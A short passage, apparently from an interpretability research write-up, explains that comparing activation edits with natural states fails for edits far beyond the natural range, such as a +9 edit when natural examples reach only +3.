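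The control with real states works only at concept levels that natural inputs reach. If an edit moves a state to +9 and the most extreme natural example is at +3, there is no natural state with the same amount of the concept to compare it with. For edits that large, we can't completely separate the effect of adding more of the concept from the effect of leaving the natural distribution.
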